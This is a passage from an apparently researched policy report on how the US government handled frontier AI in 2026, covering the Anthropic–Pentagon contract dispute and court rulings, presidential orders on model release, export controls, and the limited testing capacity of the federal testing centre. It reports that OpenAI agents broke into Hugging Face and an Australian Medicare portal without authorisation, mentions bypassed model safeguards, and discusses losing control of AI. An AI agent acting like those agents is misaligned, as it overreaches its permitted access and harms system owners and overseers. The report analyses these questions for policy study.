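The rule followed a quarrel with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the terms of that use. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

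In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then ordered similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A ban on unlawful surveillance, such as the one Trump later put in NSPM-11, would not cover this. Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons. He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove necessary, but considered current models too unreliable to run them.

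Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement". The department objected to a supplier having a say. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon.

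If both sides meant what they said, the two restrictions would barely have limited the Pentagon at the time. But intentions change during a long contract, and a commander would not want to consult a company on whether a programme counts as mass surveillance. Anthropic's worry was equally practical, because the government's own lawyers would decide what "lawful" meant. In the 2026 survey, small majorities of national security practitioners shared its concerns and favoured limits on both uses.

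On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The Pentagon sent new contract language, but Anthropic said the new language made "virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Fortune (2026).

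On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

Anthropic's restrictions were only contract terms. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found that the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic therefore lacked the power to disable a military system, which is a power NSPM-11 forbids companies to have. An official could still argue that a contract term also "prevents use", and NSPM-11's threat to end contracts would then apply to any company that insisted on similar limits.

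### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law that Hegseth had used. In California, the government first claimed that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude once it was in military systems, then backed away from that claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic, citing the company's hostility in the press.

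On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. After declaring Anthropic a threat, they kept negotiating and told it "we are very close here". Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

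Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to exclude a company that refused these uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg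 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, he called such models "unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

The judges worried about control because they feared a machine that refuses to act, while people who hold the hazard frame mostly fear one that acts when it should not. Those people see training a model to refuse some orders as a safeguard, but the majority saw it as a possible fault. Unpredictability is also a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because the models that replace Claude are black boxes too.

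Lin's order describes one case in which Claude's refusals interfered with government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which declined some requests until Anthropic and its partners adjusted it. Anthropic's monitoring of the national security version could not interrupt the model, though any model may still refuse requests because of its training.

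On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

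Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon might not go back to using Claude. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), and no court has ruled that the Pentagon must buy from Anthropic.

### Reactions to NSPM-11 and its deadlines

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. This is broadly right, though Biden had also told agencies to adopt powerful AI and warned that delay would help competitors. The larger change is in the conditions placed on adoption. Biden required governance boards, yearly inventories of high-impact uses and protection for whistleblowers, while Trump left most such details to later guidance.

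Supporters welcomed the change for the reason Trump gave. Government Executive (2026) reported a growing view in the White House that security agencies were too slow to adopt frontier models while China was trying to build its own versions. OODA Loop titled its favourable article *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) criticised the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Judging by the public text, the criticism is fair, because the memorandum promises to respect these rights but sets up no new body to check compliance.

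Trump set eleven deadlines in the memorandum. Four items were due on 3 September 2026: the autonomous weapons directive, a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a plan for more computing power. The other seven were due on 3 October, including the testing methods, a joint strategy for managing AI risk, partnerships to protect companies from theft, and a reserve of outside experts.

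Outsiders would have trouble checking most of these. The annex is secret, White House officials review the testing methods and the risk strategy before anyone publishes them, and a security partnership with a company need not produce a public document. The autonomous weapons directive should be the easiest to check, since the Pentagon published the previous version in full. The new wording would also show how much human judgement the Pentagon still requires now that its suppliers have to accept any lawful use.

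## The American response to powerful AI models in 2026

Until 2026, American officials and their advisers were mostly assessing AI that did not yet exist. That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems first. By the end of June, the government had asked developers for early access to their best models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back, all without adopting any forecast about AGI.

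### Mythos as a tool and a weapon

The evidence about Mythos Preview was stronger than any forecast but narrower in scope. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws. Its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

Some officials wanted the government to use the model as a tool. According to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the NSA was using Mythos by mid-April, while the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was insisting that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, so it may have wanted the model for both purposes. Senator Elissa Slotkin told an Armed Services Committee hearing on 28 April that the Pentagon should use Mythos to find gaps in its own security, as Defense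 Daily's *Slotkin* reported.

Officials also treated the model as a weapon. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic had kept it from the public because it could greatly improve an adversary's hacking. Officials could hold both views because a program that finds software flaws helps attackers or defenders, depending on who runs it first.

Access also varied within the government. CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, was still waiting for Mythos Preview in June. State officials had to rely partly on Anthropic's own account of the model, which the California Cybersecurity Integration Center relayed in a late April bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026).

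### The executive order of 2 June

Mythos led the administration to consider ideas it had previously rejected. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug" (Just Security). The White House drafted an order and planned a signing ceremony with technology executives for 21 May, but Trump cancelled it a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). He had reportedly taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

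Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June, without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may consult officials about which partners to choose. The order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

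The test covers only hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus, or one that resisted attempts to switch it off, unless the model was also good at hacking. Other parts of the order deal with cyber defence. They required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies divide up the search for software flaws and distribute the repairs. They also required CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kinds of places Vice President Vance had worried about in April.

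The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This assumes that a person is behind every attack, and the order gives no instructions for cases in which an agent breaks in without anyone intending it.

Officials therefore invoked the weapon frame to justify the order, and Trump used the asset frame to limit it. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) quotes a social media post in which the White House even denied that it was overseeing AI models at all. The law firm McDermott warned clients in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that the scheme, though voluntary, might become a "standard of care", the level of caution a court expects of a responsible company.

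### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Mythos 5, to vetted users. Three days later, the US government sent the company a directive under export control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

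Officials did not explain their concern in the directive. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that they had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic also understood this to be the concern, but said the evidence it had seen amounted to a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no company could release a frontier model if the government applied this standard to everyone.

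Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders could not check its account against the directive, which gave no details. The company also conceded that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that someone would probably find a general way around them eventually. The government's concern was therefore reasonable in principle, even if the finding was minor.

Governments designed export controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign rivals, so applying them to Fable 5 put the model in that category. On paper, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not. A writer for the Harvard Law Review's blog doubted that the law covered the case, partly because the Commerce Department had said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights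 on the control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

Because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, some people suspected the order was revenge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary form of licensing imposed after the fact. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also pointed to the dispute, but acknowledged that another administration might have done the same. The dispute may explain why officials sent Anthropic an order without notice. It does not explain as well why they restricted models at all, because two weeks later the government asked OpenAI, which had a contract for classified Pentagon work, to limit its release.

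The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access the next day.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave them only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the restriction as "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

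Neither OpenAI in its notice nor Altman in his message said what officials feared. The officials were probably worried about hacking again, since the June order and the action against Anthropic both concerned it. RANE, using the asset frame, objected that such limits could slow American companies and let Chinese competitors win foreign customers.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the limited release that the voluntary order had in effect created a licensing system, and the Center for American Progress agreed. Both have a point, because a company that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will find it hard to refuse a request. But officials can give or withhold approval case by case, so companies lack the main advantage of a licence, which is knowing the rules.

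The administration reportedly completed its framework for early access in August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see the framework and whether companies could share their models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Some secrecy about the hacking test makes sense, because a published test would show developers what to train for and attackers what to try, but that reasoning hardly applies to the rules on who gets early access.

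### The incidents and the reaction to them

A different kind of incident became public from July onwards. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Anthropic's models were involved in a separate incident during a British government test.

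In June, American officials were blocking foreigners' access to Fable 5 because someone might trick it into helping with an attack. That same month, AI agents at another company were already getting into systems they should have left alone, and limits on foreign customers would have done little to prevent that.

Congress's response dealt more with power over AI releases than with control over AI. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask about the unpublished framework. Late in the summer, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to hold hearings on the export controls and GPT-5.6. Adam Conner, who wrote its article and the one in Lawfare, referred to "rogue model hacking incidents", which could mean either security breaches or losses of control. Legislators also introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. The second title comes closest to the language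 of loss of control, although a way to switch off a model would also help against criminals using it.

At the end of September, Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press described it as effectively leaving the industry to police itself. The accord was a mild response to the misbehavior of AI agents over the summer, and it gave much of the responsibility for preventing further incidents to the companies whose agents had misbehaved.

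### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump has been trying to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the name does not mean that the government expects AI far more capable than people.

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the group's other members as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump asked the group to protect Americans' interests and to coordinate federal work so that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence." The group is also supposed to consult consumers,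 religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and part of its purpose is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon's steering committee must report to Congress. Michael sits on both bodies, which might help them agree or might leave him less time for each.

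There are good reasons to put an intelligence chief in charge. Clayton can see secret assessments of Chinese AI and, through the NSA, the results of the classified hacking tests. He can also bring together agencies that would not readily share such material with a civilian regulator. But his office has no power to regulate American companies. It exists mainly to coordinate intelligence, much of it about foreign threats, and an AI system that escaped from a laboratory in California would not be a foreign threat unless another country had helped it.

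Clayton's career may explain the choice better than his office does. He is a former federal prosecutor and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and his confirmation hearing for the intelligence job was only in July. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) described him and Ferguson as joint heads, so the force is effectively led by two people who know how to enforce rules on companies. Its early work fits that background. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 19 October the force was concentrating on ways to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton had made a mostly good impression in Washington.

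Under existing law, a regulator could, for example, penalise a company for making false claims about its safeguards. Existing law is less useful when a company has described its system honestly but still cannot control it.

### Trump's remarks from September to November

Trump's statements about AI's risks changed between September and November 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). Three weeks later he created a group to report on AI's risks. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg,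 *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

This is partly a change of mind, or at least of tone, since the president would have no need for guardrails if he thought every danger was invented. But the remarks contradict each other less than they seem to, because in September he rejected the idea of extinction and in November he accepted unspecified dangers short of it. He also had political reasons to sound more careful in the weeks around the midterm elections, when public distrust of AI was growing. The condition about China was the same one he had given in May for cancelling the first version of the order, but he had changed his mind about how much caution the United States could exercise without losing its lead.

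### Hazard or wider weapon?

On one interpretation, the hazard frame entered American policy in 2026. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, lists "rogue behavior" by advanced models among the reasons the administration changed course in June, along with Mythos's hacking ability and the quarrel with Anthropic. That month's presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, did require agencies to buy AI that people can control.

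The other interpretation is that officials kept the weapon frame and added hacking to a list that already included biological and chemical weapons. The two can be tested against what the government did about frontier models in June and July:

| | If officials feared a weapon | If officials feared loss of control | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities to test | Hacking and weapons design | Deception and unauthorised action as well | Tested for hacking |
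| People to restrict | Adversaries and criminals | The developer too | Barred foreign nationals, then limited OpenAI's customers |
| When to step in | Before outsiders get the model | During training and internal testing | Stepped in around release |

The government's actions fit the weapon interpretation better on every point. The last row is the strongest evidence, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation at OpenAI, and a rule that depends on the release date might not have applied to them yet. The timing also weakens Klare's explanation, since the order came seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that breach. Officials may have heard about such behaviour privately, and laboratories had already published experiments in which models misbehaved, but the order does not mention such behaviour.

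The comparison is somewhat unfair to officials who worried about control. Export controls can only restrict foreign access, so an official who wanted to stop a model for another reason might have used them because nothing else was available. The administration's actions since the summer are also harder to classify. Clayton's group is examining the companies' own behavior, which the June measures hardly addressed.

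Fear of AI as a weapon and fear of losing control of it sometimes call for the same measures. Repairing a hospital's software protects it against both a criminal using an AI model and an AI agent acting on its own. A test of hacking ability also measures one of the skills a system would need to escape. But the two fears lead to different decisions once American defenders have the best model and have fixed the flaws it found. Someone worried about a weapon could then reasonably approve the model's release and move on to the next one. Someone worried about loss of control would still want to know what the model does when nobody is attacking it, and might want the developer to stop training its successor until that was known.

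## Technical expertise inside government

To find out how a frontier model behaves when nobody is attacking it, the government needs people who can run the model, design tests for it and notice when the results are misleading. Few civil servants can do this. Most of the unclassified work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small Commerce Department body that estimated China was eight months behind the United States in AI.

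### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and turned it towards national security and foreign AI. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as the same core mission under a new name. The testing work did continue, but the goals changed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the staff concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Their stated mission includes looking for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, but not in American ones.

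The longer name in that title dates from the autumn of 2026, when federal agencies adopted President Trump's preferred term for AI. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The centre's job is still to test commercial models.

CAISI cannot require developers to submit models for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the centre test their models, and the Trump administration later renegotiated the terms, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers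 can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

### What the testers found

Most of the results CAISI has published since 2025 are about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December and matched an Anthropic model from February in hacking. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months overall and four months in hacking.

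In July CAISI and its British counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, but the network had no defenders, so its success shows only that it could break into a small, badly protected system. In a separate test with 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which the best models did about 20 times.

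NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for making the weights public. That is slower than the 72 hours CNAS had asked for, but fast for a small centre.

How freely CAISI may publish is in dispute. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked two White House officials about press reports that they had told the centre to stop releasing its findings. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped. Yet both assessments above appeared after Budd's letter. NIST also lists a later assessment of another Chinese model, along with advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. So the centre has kept publishing, and its staff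 work on hazards that the mission text leaves out. Outsiders seldom see how it rates American models, including unreleased ones.

### Budget, staff and leadership

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. ABC News reports $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a baseline of $11 million and a request for $28 million in fiscal year 2027.

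IFP estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the president's AI Action Plan assigns to it and $26 million for a bare version, which the budget request would cover. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to put the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million, so CAISI would grow while the agency whose scientists it works with shrinks.

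ABC News calls the centre "tiny" and reports departures, without giving its headcount or the number who left. A rough guess at its size can be made from IFP's estimate that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and $15 million for just over 40, with nothing left for computing. Other agencies can lend staff, which would raise the total.

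The institute's leadership has been unstable. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

White House officials have meanwhile taken more control. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, in the spring Lutnick invited the president's science adviser and the national cyber director to help run CAISI, and by October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Supporters think the closer tie could bring the centre money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry.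 Both could happen, because a tester who works near the president is more likely to be heard about an urgent danger but will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses a company the president favours.

Obernolte's bill could give the centre some protection, since it is harder for a commerce secretary to rename or redirect an office that Congress has written into law. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

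### The NSA, the Energy laboratories and the Pentagon

CAISI can draw on other agencies' expertise through a task force it chairs. The task force began in November 2024 with the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

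The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect AI systems from theft and tampering. The agency's professional hackers can tell whether a flaw found by a model would be useful to an attacker. That is a good reason to give the NSA a leading role in the classified hacking tests, as Trump did in June. But the agency keeps its staffing secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its people understand frontier models as well as they understand networks.

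The Department of Energy's laboratories have nuclear weapons designers and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. AI developers depend on the government to properly test whether a model reveals how to build a nuclear bomb, because their own staff may not know the secrets they would be checking for. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the department's nuclear security agency on a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones.

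GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon, which has the most money, could not fully identify its AI workforce or forecast how many people it would need, because it had not finished defining that workforce. The department had described the kinds of AI work it needed and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientists. It had not put anyone in charge of the remaining work, which included marking AI posts in its personnel databases, or set a timetable for it. Any vacancy rate for the Pentagon's AI workforce is therefore unreliable.

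The Government Accountability Office (GAO) made three recommendations. The Pentagon replied in August 2024 that it would mark the posts by September 2026 and finish the other steps by March 2027, but that it needed more money. It had sent no update a year later, and in September 2025 all three recommendations were still open, though GAO considered one partly met. That was seven years after the department made AI talent a strategic priority and four years after NSCAI named the shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle to using AI.

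### Why the government struggles to hire and keep experts

Pay is the most obvious reason agencies struggle to hire AI researchers. The top ordinary federal salary in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, and leading laboratories pay experienced researchers several times that. IFP points out that agencies already have special authority to pay senior scientists more than this limit, so the cap explains less than it seems to. Stock may be a bigger obstacle. AI companies pay their staff partly in stock, and federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. A researcher who joins CAISI from a laboratory may have to give up valuable stock or stay out of the cases where their expertise is needed.

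Hiring and security clearances take time. The government aims to fill an ordinary job within 80 days and often takes longer. A top-secret clearance can add most of a year, and the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic as a company. By the time new testers can read the classified material, developers may have replaced the models they were hired to test.

Experts need computing power as well as good pay. IFP's full budget would put about 7 percent, or under $6 million a year, into computing. That would pay for tests, but not for training a frontier model or repeating a developer's larger experiments, which is how researchers learn why a model behaves as it does. Testing is also slow. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem, guessed the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

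Access to models is uneven too. While CISA waited for Mythos Preview, its staff had to judge the danger from what other people told them.

### Relying on what developers say

IFP describes briefings on frontier AI as infrequent, "high-level and sanitized". Companies keep much of what they know secret to protect it from competitors, and few people in government have the time or skill to ask for more. If this is right, officials who depend on these briefings will tend to adopt the developers' view of how fast AI is advancing and which risks matter.

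DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a useful case because both DeepSeek and the US government's CAISI tested it. When CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, it got the same score, which suggests that it had set the model up properly and that DeepSeek had reported that result honestly. But DeepSeek's choice of tests made V4 look about six months closer to the best American models than CAISI's did. An agency that had only DeepSeek's report would have badly underestimated the American lead, even with accurate scores.

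American officials are already wary of Chinese companies, so a developer they trust is a greater worry. In 2024, OpenAI briefed senior officials on its lead, and DeepSeek later surprised the government as much as the company. The officials may have failed to anticipate DeepSeek because they relied on OpenAI's view, or because they were already counting on export controls.

Officials seem to depend on AI developers for facts more than for conclusions. Ben Buchanan and David Sacks both talked to the leading companies, but Buchanan concluded that AGI was near, while Sacks called such forecasts wrong. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's newest models off the market even though the company insisted that the flaws were minor.

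More experts would not automatically give the government an independent view. NSCAI had several, and they thought AGI was decades away. People hired from the laboratories today would bring the laboratories' current expectations with them. Even the government's own tests come partly from the industry. OpenAI developed one of the nine that CAISI used on V4.

### Recruits, reservists and borrowed staff

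The administration has tried several ways around the hiring problem. In June 2026, NSPM-11 ordered a reserve of outside AI experts, due in October, and a training curriculum for national security staff. The reserve resembles the civilian corps that NSCAI proposed and Congress never created. It could supply a specialist quickly in an emergency if its members already hold clearances. Training could help officials ask companies better questions, but it will not teach many of them to run an evaluation. Two months after the reserve was due, it is too early to judge either by results.

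In December 2025, the government's personnel office announced the Tech Force, a plan to bring in about 1,000 technologists, mainly people early in their careers, for two years each. They can repair old software and build new tools, which agencies badly need. But judging a frontier model takes experience that most of them will not have when they start, and their terms will end at about the time they have gained some.

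In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the reserve: the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's product chief, and a former head of research at OpenAI. Each was expected to serve about 120 hours a year, which together amounts to about a quarter of one full-time job. Some of their companies sell to the Pentagon, so the army has to keep them away from many of the decisions on which their advice would be most useful.

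A 1970 law also lets agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, but not from private companies. IFP considers such loans a stopgap. CAISI has also advertised for outside experts, according to *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026).

The centre's joint research with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has produced something more concrete. The centre announced the partnership in February 2025, and the first test appeared twenty months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Government officials chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the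 answers right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but still answered it.

Officials could not have learned that from a developer's assurance that its model detects risky requests. But they have replaced some of their dependence on developers with dependence on Scale, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the decisions itself. To do that, CAISI needs to employ chemists and engineers who can tell when one of the 600 questions is a bad one.

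## The United Kingdom, NATO and other allies

Britain already has the kind of testing body that CAISI's supporters want. Its AI Security Institute employs more than a hundred technical specialists and has several times CAISI's budget. British leaders have also warned about losing control of AI more plainly than American leaders have. Britain's armed forces, like NATO, still treat AI mostly as equipment in their planning.

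### Three risk papers and a new institute

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government published three papers on AI risk. One covered risks only to 2025. The Independent's *Rishi Sunak delivers speech on AI* reported that the Government Office for Science expected AI to make cyberattacks more frequent and sophisticated, and to help terrorists with propaganda, attack planning and biological weapons. A second paper discussed the abilities and dangers of frontier models more broadly. Computer Weekly reported that it covered disinformation, market power, job losses and the loss of human control, but that officials saw the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits.

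The third paper, also from GO-Science, set out scenarios for 2030. It said there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI that people had failed to align or control, though many experts thought this highly unlikely. Six months later, RAND's team looked at similarly thin evidence and found nothing compelling to suggest an AI takeover within 30 years. The two statements are compatible, but the British one gives a minister more reason to fund research.

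As prime minister, Rishi Sunak founded and funded the AI Safety Institute. In *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he argued that companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own systems and that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He did not want to rush into regulation, so Britain hired experts without first passing an AI law. In a briefing for a January 2026 debate, the House of Lords Library noted that the country still had no AI-specific legislation, although before winning the 2024 election Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models.

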